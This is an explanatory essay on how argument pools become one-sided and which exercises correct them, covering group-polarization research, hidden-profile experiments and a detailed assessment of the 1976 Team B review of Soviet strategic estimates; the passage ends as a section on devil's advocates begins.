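# Team B, devil's advocates, adversarial collaborations and forecasting tournaments: which exercises correct one-sided arguments

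## What is a one-sided argument pool, and how does one form?

People who must judge a disputed question, such as how strong a rival country's army is or whether a new technology will cause a disaster, rely mostly on arguments that other people found. An argument pool is all the arguments on a question that circulate in a group or a public debate. The pool is one-sided when one side has a larger share of the arguments than it would if people had searched equally hard on both sides. A fair-minded reader of such a pool can reach a wrong answer even if they judge every argument in it correctly.

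Governments, scientists and forecasters have tried several remedies. In competitive analysis, two teams receive the same evidence and write separate assessments. In the best-known case, a group of outsiders called Team B reviewed US estimates of the Soviet Union in 1976. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against a group's preferred view, whatever he or she believes, and a red team is a group assigned to challenge an organization's plans or judgments. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree run a joint study after agreeing on the test and how to interpret its results. Some forecasting projects pair specialists with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, and have the two groups explain their probabilities to each other. Funding skepticism about catastrophe from advanced AI would be a similar remedy.

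### Persuasive arguments theory

Social psychologists took up the idea of an argument pool to explain group polarization: when people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they tend to lean further that way afterward. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports that more than 200 studies had found this effect. In one of them, French students who already liked de Gaulle and disliked Americans held both attitudes more strongly after a discussion.

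In the 1970s the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed persuasive arguments theory as an explanation. Every issue has a stock of arguments on each side, and each person's starting opinion depends on the sample they know. In discussion, people mostly bring up arguments for the view they already hold, so members of a group with a common leaning hear new reasons for it and few against it. Their opinions then move toward the side with more arguments that are both new to them and convincing. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested that last step. Their subjects found arguments that were valid and new more persuasive than arguments that were valid but obvious, or new but weak. When subjects read a set of valid arguments, their attitudes shifted in the direction of the new ones.

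According to the rival explanation, social comparison, people like to be slightly ahead of the average in whatever direction their group admires, so when they learn that others share their view more than they had supposed, they become more extreme to keep their lead. This would not require them to hear any arguments, and Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more extreme after merely seeing how others had answered. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that both processes are at work, with comparison providing the motive and arguments helping. Burnstein and Vinokur replied the same year in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, where they reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization.

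Experiments on groups whose members all lean one way cannot show whether comparison or arguments drive opinion, because both theories predict the same shift. Vinokur and Burnstein's *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978) therefore used groups made up of two opposed halves of similar size. The comparison theory predicts that the gap between the halves will widen because members measure themselves against their own side, whereas the argument theory predicts that it will shrink because each half hears many new arguments, nearly all from the other side. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the gap shrank greatly. The groups as a whole also polarized, as usual, but this effect was small relative to the convergence. The halves converged less on popular discussion topics, which fits the argument theory, because people have already heard most of what the other side can offer on those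 topics.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to repair a one-sided pool. But the experiments measured attitudes, so nobody could check whether the middle positions the students ended up with were better than the ones they started with.

Evidence from outside questionnaires also challenges the theory. Meyers (1987), in *Argument and Group Decision-Making*, analyzed 45 group discussions and found that they generally did not support it. The arguments people had in mind beforehand did not match the ones they voiced, novelty was not an important predictor of how persuasive an argument was, and the theory's models predicted opinion shifts poorly until Meyers added features of the conversation itself. Brauer and colleagues identified a further cause of opinion shifts that requires no new information. In 35 groups of four, they separately varied how often each person stated a view and how often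 that person heard others state theirs. People who stated their own view more often became more extreme, and more so where group members picked up and repeated one another's arguments. The supply of arguments therefore explains only part of what happens when like-minded people talk.

### Passing arguments among the like-minded

Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, isolated the exchange of arguments more cleanly than the experiments of the 1970s had. They asked participants at the University of Groningen to choose a site for an imaginary leisure center, anywhere on a line between town A and town B. They invented the question so that nobody would arrive with their own arguments. There were twelve arguments, six for each town, and every participant started with three: two for one town and one for the other. Each session had eight people, four leaning each way. They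 sat in separate cubicles and communicated by computer, first for three rounds with the others who leaned the same way, then for four rounds with those who leaned the opposite way. In some sessions partners could send only their current opinion, in others only an argument, and in the rest both.

When people could send arguments, the camps moved apart in rounds with like-minded partners. The index of polarization rose by 1.71 points a round with arguments alone and by 1.91 with arguments and opinions together, but stayed flat with opinions alone. In rounds with opposed partners, the camps drew together in all three conditions, and nobody seems to have moved further from an opponent's view. The gap narrowed by about 2.7 points a round where people exchanged arguments and by 1.0 where they exchanged only opinions.

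The design guaranteed some of this. Everyone who leaned toward town A held the same single argument for town B, so in the like-minded rounds only arguments for A could be new. A participant could go from two arguments for A and one for B to five for A and still one for B. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people respond to a lopsided supply of arguments, but a poor guide to how often ordinary conversation produces one. Mäs and Flache also dropped six of their 18 sessions because more than one participant in each had leaned toward the town with fewer arguments. The result rests on the remaining 96 people, whose opinions followed the count of their arguments from the start.

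In their computer simulations, people split into two hostile camps only when they strongly preferred partners who agreed with them. When that preference was weak, every run ended in consensus. Occasional contact with the other side was enough to prevent a split, at least among simulated people who took each argument at face value.

### Search, exchange and weighing

An argument pool can become one-sided while people look for arguments, pass them on, or weigh them. A remedy for one of these stages may not help with the others. For example, a well-run debate cannot bring out an argument that nobody has looked for.

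The search for arguments can become unbalanced when more people are looking on one side, perhaps because somebody pays them to. Less obviously, it can also become unbalanced because people look hardest for flaws in what they already doubt. Proietti (2016), in *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, traced the consequence of this second cause in a formal model. Three people discuss a claim. Two of them start with one objection each, and the third starts with an argument in support. They share everything, and the three arguments together leave the claim undecided. Then each examines more closely whatever went against his or her starting view. One of the objectors finds a rebuttal to the supporting argument, the supporter finds a rebuttal to the objections, and they disagree again, although nobody hid anything or reasoned badly. The paper shows that this can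 happen but has no data on how often it does.

A group may never hear an argument that one of its members has found. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrated this with a committee of three choosing between two options. Seven facts favor option A and four favor option B. All three members know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and each member also knows two of the other six facts for A. Everyone therefore prefers B, knowing four facts for it and only three for A, even though the committee's combined facts favor A. Psychologists later named this arrangement a hidden profile. Members can identify the best option only by combining the different facts they hold, but the group spends its time on the facts that everybody already knows.

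Part of the reason is probability. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows. Stasser and Titus added that people tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they prefer, and in a hidden profile nearly everyone starts out preferring the wrong one.

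Stasser and Titus tested this with students who met in groups of four to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes and the other two had four each. When every member read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's eight good points, though the four members together had all of them, and 18% of those groups chose A. Discussion didn't help, although the instructions had mentioned that other members might know different things. Among students whose information all favored candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the meeting to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided information all included at least two people who favored A from the start, which suggests that a dissenter can matter. Later experiments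 on this are covered under devil's advocates. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean best on the information the group held, which need not be correct.

Even when people hear a balanced set of arguments, they may weigh them unevenly. In a survey experiment reported in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) had 1,078 people in Germany read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity, such as coal or offshore wind, and rate how persuasive each one was. People gave higher ratings to arguments that matched their existing attitude. Some experiments have found that balanced arguments make people's attitudes more extreme, and others have not. Banisch and Shamon suggest that the result depends on the strength of the bias. Hearing both sides moderates a person's attitude, but biased weighing makes it more extreme, and above a critical level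 of bias the second effect is stronger. They estimated that the bias was below that level for gas and biomass and above it for coal, wind and solar power. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so the estimates may not apply to Germans in general, let alone to other disputes.

### Eight arguments against two

A worked example shows how far a lopsided search for arguments can mislead. Suppose there are ten arguments for a claim and ten against it, all independent and equally strong, and each should shift the odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at 50% and sees all twenty should stay there, because the arguments cancel out. Now suppose many people have looked for arguments in favor and few have looked for arguments against, and together they have found eight in favor and two against.

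A reader who adds up the arguments in circulation finds six more for than against. The odds become 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 92%. Every argument was sound, and the reader gave each one its proper weight.

People come close enough to adding up the arguments they hear for the example to apply. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both moved opinion, and that a version of the theory in which people only average what they hear could not explain the effect of number.

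A reader who knows about the unequal effort can correct for it by estimating how many arguments exist on each side. If the search in favor finds about eight in ten of the arguments that exist, and it found eight, then there are probably about ten. The search against found only two, but if it finds about two in ten, the estimate for that side is also ten. With equal estimates for both sides, the reader returns to 50%.

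That 50% is much less reliable than the 50% of someone who has read all twenty arguments, because chance strongly affects the result when a search catches only a fifth of what exists. The probability of finding exactly two arguments against the claim is 30% if ten exist, but it is still 20% if only five exist and 23% if fifteen do. The full evidence would put the claim at 88% with five arguments against it and at 12% with fifteen. The reader also has to guess the search effort correctly. If the search for arguments against the claim catches four in ten, finding two suggests that five exist rather than ten, and the reader should put the claim at 88%.

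Discounting removes misplaced confidence, but it doesn't tell the reader what the eight missing arguments are. Outside a worked example, arguments differ in strength and affect one another, so one of the missing eight might refute half of the arguments in favor. The reader can't know this unless somebody looks for the missing arguments.

Most people do not discount one-sided arguments nearly enough. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of court cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, would vote for the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments and were reminded of this repeatedly in the instructions. The arguments added no facts to the background that all the students had. In a version with actors delivering the arguments on video, students who heard only the plaintiff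 predicted 12.6 votes, those who heard only the defendant predicted 7.7, and those who heard both predicted 9.9. Students who got only one side also gave narrower ranges of uncertainty, although their predictions were generally somewhat less accurate.

Brenner and colleagues asked students, before they made their predictions, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This reduced the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so they seem to have overlooked it until they were asked, rather than dismissed it as weak.

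Those students knew that half the case was missing, but readers of a public debate often don't. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied people who didn't know they were missing arguments. They had 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, while the others read only one of these sets. People who read one side felt as well informed as the control group and were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale). Those who read only the case for merging were 33 percentage points more likely than the control group to recommend it, and those who read only the case for staying separate were 32 points less likely.

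Half of the one-sided readers then received the missing arguments. Overall, they then recommended merging about as often as the control group did. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to stick, and report this as a failed prediction. The result supports the idea that new arguments can repair a one-sided view, though slightly less strongly than it appears to. About two-thirds of these readers kept their original recommendation, so the matching average could hide two groups whose recommendations still differed. The school was also imaginary, so no reader had a reputation or career to protect.

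### When the lopsided pool is right

A tally of eight to two can also come from a balanced search. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a claim and two against, and people search equally hard on both sides and find 80% of the arguments on each. They will have about eight arguments for and two against. The full evidence supports the claim at 96%, so a reader who naively added up the arguments found and arrived at 92% would be, if anything, too cautious. An organizer who mistook the tally for bias and trimmed the pool to two arguments on each side would pull readers down to 50%, making them much less accurate.

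The goal should therefore be an equal search for arguments on each side, not an equal number of them. The pool itself doesn't show whether the search was equal, so one has to know who was looking, how hard they looked, and what they would have reported if they had found the opposite. One-sided evidence is also most dangerous on close questions. Brenner and colleagues found that it misled their students most when the jury was evenly split, and did little harm when the jury was nearly unanimous.

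Correction means adding missing arguments to the pool and moving judgment closer to what the full evidence supports. Entrenchment means leaving people more committed to the view they started with, or replacing one imbalance with another. We can distinguish the two in any exercise, from Team B to a forecasting tournament, by checking whether new arguments entered the pool, whether judgments moved, and whether they moved toward what proved true.

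An exercise can do well on one of these and fail another. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the members of each group had all the facts they needed between them, but most groups still chose the wrong candidate. Vinokur and Burnstein's students changed their positions a lot on questions that had no correct answer. The question about truth is the hardest to answer, because nobody yet knows whether a forecast about the next fifty years is right. For such a forecast, we can check only whether the new arguments were good and whether they changed people's minds.

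## What did the 1976 Team B exercise change, and was it right?

During the Cold War, the US intelligence agencies wrote the president a yearly National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It covered how many missiles the Soviets had, how well they worked and what Soviet leaders wanted them for. The agencies' forecasts had been both far too high and far too low. In 1957 they expected as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, but there were four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by the middle of 1970, and there were 1,371. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of a CIA history, Garthoff traces the second error partly to an assumption that Soviet leaders would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack and wouldn't try to match the American force.

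### How the Board got its experiment

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, thought the agencies were still underestimating the Soviets. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and the former Treasury secretary George Shultz. At a lunch in June 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested that the Board send President Ford its views on the estimates, according to a briefing note by Ober (1975), *Talker for Lunch with PFIAB Thursday, August 7, 1975*. On the morning of August 8, Kissinger told Ford that the Board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit," but that the estimates could be improved, according to the notes to the State Department's document collection *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. Later that day, the Board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson,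 handed Ford a letter proposing a competitive analysis.

William Colby, the director of Central Intelligence, resisted. With the unanimous agreement of the agency heads, he proposed that the Board examine an estimate then being prepared before deciding what it wanted. In December he sent Anderson detailed comments, with a copy for the White House. Colby (1975) explained in *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* that he feared Ford would get "a very erroneous impression" of the 1974 and 1975 estimates.

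Three Board members, including Teller, studied the new estimate and found weaknesses, and the Board asked again in April 1976. In an internal memo on their paper, the CIA's *PFIAB Study*, an official urged colleagues not to look defensive, but warned that a rival group writing its own estimates would be extremely hard to accommodate "without prostituting" the intelligence process.

George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed to the experiment. A CIA official, George Carver, met one of the three Board members in Chicago to discuss the ground rules, then drafted the letter in which the Board would propose them to the CIA. He called it "the PFIAB Treaty," after the Board's initials. Bush wrote on Carver's note, "let her fly!! OK." By June the two sides had agreed on rules that put Bush in charge of the exercise and had the outsiders write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

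### Three panels and a lawyer's brief

Team B consisted of three panels, though people usually speak of it as one group. One panel examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another examined Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives. Board members helped choose the people on all three. The panels' opponents, the "A Team," were the government analysts already working on the 1976 estimate, which covered far more than these three questions.

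*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the report of Pipes's Team B panel, says in its introduction that the organizers deliberately picked analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The panel included two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt, and its advisers included the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a young arms control official, Paul Wolfowitz. They were asked to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimators believed, and nobody was assigned to look for a good case for the opposite.

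According to minutes released with the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the panel agreed at its first meeting, on August 18, that its product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Pipes observed that the Board had given them no fixed mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. They had twelve weeks, and several members could spare only a day or two a week.

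Team B's members argued among themselves. In September Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. Vogt disagreed, saying that the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use its own. The summary of their report gives only one position, that Soviet leaders seemed to have concluded they could fight and win a nuclear war.

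The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) is the main official review of what happened next. The committee's staff read the documents and interviewed people from both teams and the Board. The two sides had drafted separately, with little contact, and then confronted each other at three formal meetings. On the technical questions, the committee found "a mutual give-and-take" and concluded that the outsiders had clearly contributed constructively. Pipes's panel also made some useful technical criticisms, but neither side changed its position much on the broader issues.

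The committee blamed the organizers for most of this. They had filled Pipes's panel from one segment of opinion, which made the outcome "predetermined." They monitored it loosely, and its members spent much of their effort attacking years-old estimates instead of writing the agreed alternatives to the current one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate outsiders. People also wrongly cast the agencies as doves, when their analysts held a wide range of views.

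Details of the exercise leaked to the press several times, most prominently in a New York Times article of December 26, 1976. The committee never found out who was responsible, but it did establish that a claim in the press, that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees," was false. Earlier, on December 2, after a CIA official had ruled out declassifying the report, Pipes told his panel he would urge the Board to get it to as large an audience as possible. The members discussed releasing the unclassified parts or writing articles on the same subject. Wolfowitz, however, worried that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the panel.

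### Why the technical panels went better

The committee's explanation was the makeup of Pipes's panel, and its one-sided selection surely mattered. But the other panels also thought the agencies had underrated the Soviets. According to the CIA minutes of a joint meeting on September 9, Roland Herbst of the accuracy panel said his group believed that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate allowed, while acknowledging that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the most important new missiles. Two members of the air defense panel thought the Soviets could probably cut an attacking bomber force to 10 or 15% of its original size. The same Board had helped choose the members of these panels, yet they still had a productive exchange with the agencies' analysts.

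The type of question probably mattered more. Missile accuracy is measurable, so two people who disagree about it can narrow the gap by comparing the same test results with American experience, and each can say in advance what result would change their mind. That was much harder with Soviet objectives. Pipes's panel held that Soviet leaders act cautiously when the overall balance of power is against them and press their advantage when it is in their favor. On this view, both caution and boldness are evidence of aggressive aims. The panel may have been right, but the agencies' analysts could not have pointed to any Soviet behavior that would have counted against its view.

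Publicity is a weaker explanation for the gap between the panels, because they confronted each other in private. It may explain why nobody softened their position afterward. Someone who hopes to publish a case has less reason to concede parts of it, and after the December article a concession by either side could have become news.

No one can separate these causes cleanly, because there were only three panels and Pipes's differed from the others in its subject, its freedom and the prominence of its members. An organizer could still learn from the comparison that opponents have more to say to each other when they start from a question with a measurable answer. The committee did not examine whether they then reach the right answer, and its report "makes no attempt to judge" which side was correct about the Soviet Union.

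### Three senators disagree

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat and one of three committee members who attached their own views to the report, saw nothing wrong with the selection. He argued that the Board wanted to know why the estimates had misled their readers, so it made sense to turn to people who had disagreed with them. For such an experiment in 1962, he wrote, the right people would have been the analysts who had doubted the "missile gap," the supposed Soviet lead in missiles around 1960. He thought a panel that mirrored the whole range of opinion would only have reproduced the committee habits it was supposed to challenge. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will call it unrepresentative whoever is on it. Sponsors of later exercises, from intelligence red teams to a US climate panel in 2025, have also had to choose between dissenters and a representative panel.

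This is a good argument if the dissenters' case was missing from the pool, but that is not obvious. Air Force intelligence had argued since 1960 that the Soviets sought decisive military superiority, and Garthoff notes that it repeated this dissent in most estimates for thirty years. In 1974 all three military services dissented along similar lines. But Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, pointed out that for most of that time the dissents had appeared only in small footnotes, and that dissenters had only recently won the right to set out their views alongside the main text. An argument can circulate among specialists for years without reaching a president who reads only the summary. Even so, if the problem was that dissents were hard to find, printing them more prominently would have been a simpler remedy than a new team.

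Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought the talk of competition was "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. He wrote that the Board's letters showed its members were more interested in altering the conclusions than in improving their quality. The agencies already had a right to dissent and used it often, and the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department. Adding outsiders with known views and a mandate to advocate them had "intimidated and stifled" analysts with more balanced opinions. Hart also objected to replacing a judgment about what was likely with a worst case.

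Hart named no analyst who had kept quiet, and intimidation is hard to document. The 1976 estimate offers some evidence against his claim, because it includes a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau that was less alarmed than Team B. The bureau doubted that Soviet leaders expected any gain over the next ten years that would substantially change their behavior. But Garthoff found that the CIA's own statements about Soviet objectives became more cautious and equivocal, roughly as one would expect from people under pressure.

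Wallop's main objection was that the committee couldn't judge the quality of two rival estimates, or recommend improvements, without asking which was closer to the truth, since a good estimate is an accurate one. He thought the committee had let its opinions on that question in anyway, "through the windows," when it described one side as broad and the other as preconceived. In his view, the agencies had been wrong for ten years in a row, saying first that the Soviets wouldn't try to build as many missiles as the United States had, then that they wouldn't substantially exceed the American number, and then that they wouldn't seek the ability to win a nuclear war. He thought this record called for a team that leaned the other way.

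Moynihan proposed a similar test of which line of argument had best predicted and explained events. Nobody could apply it properly in 1978, but historians have since gained access to Soviet archives, former Soviet officers and many declassified estimates.

### Missile accuracy

The committee praised the accuracy panel's exchange with the agencies, and there is now an answer to how accurate the Soviet missiles were. Accuracy mattered because the Soviets had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. If those warheads were accurate enough, a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. Analysts measured accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads would land.

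*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. When the first of these missiles appeared in 1974, the US agencies estimated their error at about 470 meters at best. The Team B panel challenged that figure. The agencies disputed the panel's conclusions at first, but estimates after 1976 generally assumed an error of about 400 meters. The error recorded in the Soviet documents is 650 to 700 meters.

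The official figure was therefore already too alarming by about 200 meters before the outsiders arrived, and the revision added another 70 meters to the error. Both teams overestimated Soviet capability. Arguing that the Soviets were better than the estimate could only help if they were, and no panel had the task of arguing that they were worse.

It is less clear how much harm this did. Podvig regards the change from 470 to 400 meters as insignificant by itself. The estimates for the next generation of missiles had larger consequences. The agencies credited those missiles with an accuracy of 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners counted on 350 to 400. Garthoff attributes these later overestimates to the agencies' reading of Soviet flight tests in 1977 and 1978 rather than to Team B. The two accounts are compatible if the panel influenced the first revision and the tests prompted the second.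 In 1981 the agencies reported that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80% of the American silos they attacked, using two warheads on each. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached that capability.

There is no comparable check on the air defense panel. Garthoff calls Soviet air defenses ineffective against American strategic bombers, which is evidence against the panel's forecast that 10 to 15% of them would survive. But he does not examine the panel's work, and no war tested the forecast.

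### The claims of Pipes's panel

Garthoff went through the panel's claims about weapons and spending one by one. He is not a neutral judge, since in 1978 he had published a critique of this way of inferring Soviet intentions, but he mostly compared the claims with things anyone can count.

| Team B's position in 1976 | What happened, according to Garthoff |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | They had 235, with a considerably shorter range than Team B thought |
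| They would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | They did not |
| They might convert SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | They converted none |
| The needs of the civilian economy did not limit military programs | CIA analysts concluded in 1982 that military spending had grown about 2% a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases |
| Civil defense was an important part of a plan to fight and win a nuclear war | CIA studies a few years later put immediate deaths at 15 million even if the Soviets had fully evacuated and sheltered their city populations |

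Garthoff concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved to be wrong, always in the direction of greater danger. Two of his comparisons are less damaging to Team B than that suggests. Until 1982 the CIA also believed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year, so the A Team's side made much the same mistake. Garthoff also faults Team B for criticizing the agencies' forecast that a mobile missile, the SS-16, would remain a small program, because the Soviets deployed none. Team B was wrong about the outcome but had a point about Soviet plans, since Podvig's documents show that in the mid-1970s the Soviets planned to deploy about 260 by 1985. They gave the missile up because it was unsatisfactory and agreed to eliminate it in arms talks.

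The panel focused mainly on Soviet intentions. It held that Soviet leaders rejected the American idea of mutual deterrence, in which each side avoids war because the other could destroy it in return, and were working toward the ability to fight and win a war. It warned of a threat that might peak between about 1980 and 1983. It thought the Soviets might well expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. By 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and proposing radical disarmament.

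A failed forecast about behavior doesn't settle what Soviet leaders believed in 1976. The best evidence of that is a set of interviews with former Soviet officers and officials in the early 1990s. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment paid for them, and its director, Andrew Marshall, had briefed Team B, so the office had no obvious motive to embarrass the team. Podvig reports that senior officers strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike or war-fighting capability. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all of those interviewed had thought that the United States was preparing a first strike. The Soviets' large land-based missiles worried Washington, but they kept building them because they were cheaper than submarines and because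 geography made submarines difficult to deploy.

Retired officers have reasons to describe their old plans as defensive, and Podvig did not think their word was enough, so he looked at what the Soviets had spent money on. They strengthened their silos, protected missile electronics against radiation, built mobile missiles and early-warning radars, and developed a command system that would still work after an attack. He took all this as preparation to retaliate. Pipes's panel had seen some of the same activity, but at the meeting of September 8, 1976, its members generally agreed that the protection of Soviet command posts and communications showed a determination to survive and win a war.

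Protecting one's forces fits both readings, so the useful evidence is about programs that only an attacker would badly need. A country planning to destroy a thousand American silos in a first strike needs accurate warheads above all. Podvig found that accuracy was not a high priority for the Soviets. In the late 1970s they were developing guided warheads that would have been much more accurate, and they considered deploying them but did not. This makes a first-strike plan unlikely. It is weaker evidence against the milder claim that Soviet generals thought about how to fight a nuclear war if one came, which they could do without wanting one. Podvig thinks the momentum of the defense industry drove the Soviet programs more than any strategy did, though he does not describe the programs as benign.

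### What Team B was right about

The fairest contemporary verdict came from officials on the agencies' side. In February 1977 the staff that coordinated the intelligence community reread the estimates since 1960 and drafted a review of Team B's report, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). The reviewers called Team B's alternative view "asserted, not documented," and found its charge that the agencies had always underestimated Soviet aims far too simple. They also rejected its suggestion that estimators had played down the buildup to please policymakers. They thought the low forecasts of the 1960s came from an honest but shortsighted reading of the evidence.

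Even so, the reviewers upheld much of Team B's criticism of method and called its central complaint "close to the mark." Team B accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging," or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The reviewers found the charge "sustained." If analysts had read Soviet military writings more closely, they would have been readier to expect the Soviets to want more missiles than the United States had, rather than the same number. The reviewers also agreed that estimators often compared the strength of the two sides without doing the analysis to support it, and that few people in the agencies had time to study Soviet thinking in depth.

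Defenders emphasize this part of the record. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* reprinted extracts from the panel's report with a short introduction. The introduction credits the panel with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and warns that American analysts still make some of the same errors. It does not compare the panel's forecasts with what happened, and the extracts omit the panel's sentence explaining that the organizers had chosen its members for their somber views.

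Pipes and his colleagues had defended the adversary method in recommendations they sent to the Board with their report. They wanted an outside team to challenge the estimates periodically, perhaps every second year at first, with different members each time. They also sensibly proposed that every major estimate include a review of how earlier estimates on the subject had turned out, although such a review would have been awkward for Team B. They preferred that it be written by analysts who had not worked on the earlier estimates.

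A criticism of method can be sound without showing which way the estimates are wrong. An analyst who assumes that the other side thinks like his own may miss its fears as well as its ambitions. Garthoff gives an example that the critics overlooked. For years the estimators failed to understand why the Soviets built so many medium-range bombers and missiles, because Americans thought mainly about weapons that could cross an ocean, while the Soviets had NATO forces close by. Someone who took Soviet thinking as seriously as Team B recommended might well have found the belief, common among the officers interviewed later, that the United States was about to strike first.

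Team B was also correcting the underestimates of the 1960s, an error that was already passing. By Garthoff's account, every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. Of 17 weapon systems, the agencies' predicted date of first deployment was too early for ten and too late for one. At the joint meeting in September 1976, one participant remarked that underestimates and overestimates of Soviet strength tended to follow each other in cycles, but nobody seems to have asked where in the cycle they were. Garthoff suggested that the agencies had needed a more imaginative "Team C."

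### What changed in the estimate, and in policy

In the 1976 estimate the CIA wrote that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States if war occurred, but it did not say whether they thought this realistic. The military services added that Soviet leaders considered the goal attainable, and the State Department denied that it was a practical objective for them. These three positions were further apart than before. Garthoff thinks that Team B encouraged the military services to go further in their dissent but had little direct effect on the rest. The CIA did describe Soviet civil defense as more extensive than it had previously understood, but its analysts had begun to re-examine the subject before Team B complained. A change in procedure is easier to trace. Early in 1977 the director of Central Intelligence told the Board that estimators would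 label any judgment comparing the two sides' strength and explain its basis.

Podvig credits the panel with more influence than Garthoff does. He links the panel to the next year's estimate, in which the agencies reported that the Soviets rejected American ideas of strategic stability and aimed to be able to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. By March 1980, however, the CIA had returned to describing rough parity and mutual deterrence, over the objections of the military services.

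The panel's views spread quickly outside the agencies. In the summer of 1977, Pipes made the case to the public in a magazine article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War." Moynihan wrote in February 1978 that in about a year the panel's views had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy." Four years after the exercise, an essayist in The New York Review of Books, who thought all of Team B's conclusions wrong or distorted, complained that they had become even more influential and had enormously affected defense spending. Cahn and Prados (1993) examined the panel's effect on the buildup of the 1980s in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, whose subtitle indicates the scale of the cost they had in mind.

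It is hard to say how much of that buildup Team B caused. Some of its sponsors and members were also organizing the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against arms control and détente, and they would have made these arguments without access to secret data. The Soviet force was growing, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did more than any report could to make Americans fear Soviet intentions. The exercise gave the arguments more authority, because Team B's members could claim that they had seen the same evidence as the CIA and reached a more alarming conclusion. Readers of the leaked version had no way to learn how the organizers had picked those members.

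Pipes joined the staff of the National Security Council under President Reagan and asked what the CIA had done with the report, but the administration did not pursue the matter. By then, fear that Soviet missiles could soon destroy American missiles in their silos had helped win support for a new missile, the MX. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX in the existing silos.

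## Does appointing a devil's advocate improve a group's thinking?

Pipes and his panel believed the case they made against the agencies. A group that has no such people, or would rather not invite them, can appoint one of its own members to argue against its plans. Psychologists call this contrived dissent, as opposed to the genuine dissent of people who hold the opposing view. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says contrived dissent appeals to organizations because they hope to get the stimulating effect of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it. She doubts that they can. Experimenters have tested the idea for about fifty years, and their results depend a good deal on what they compared the advocate with.

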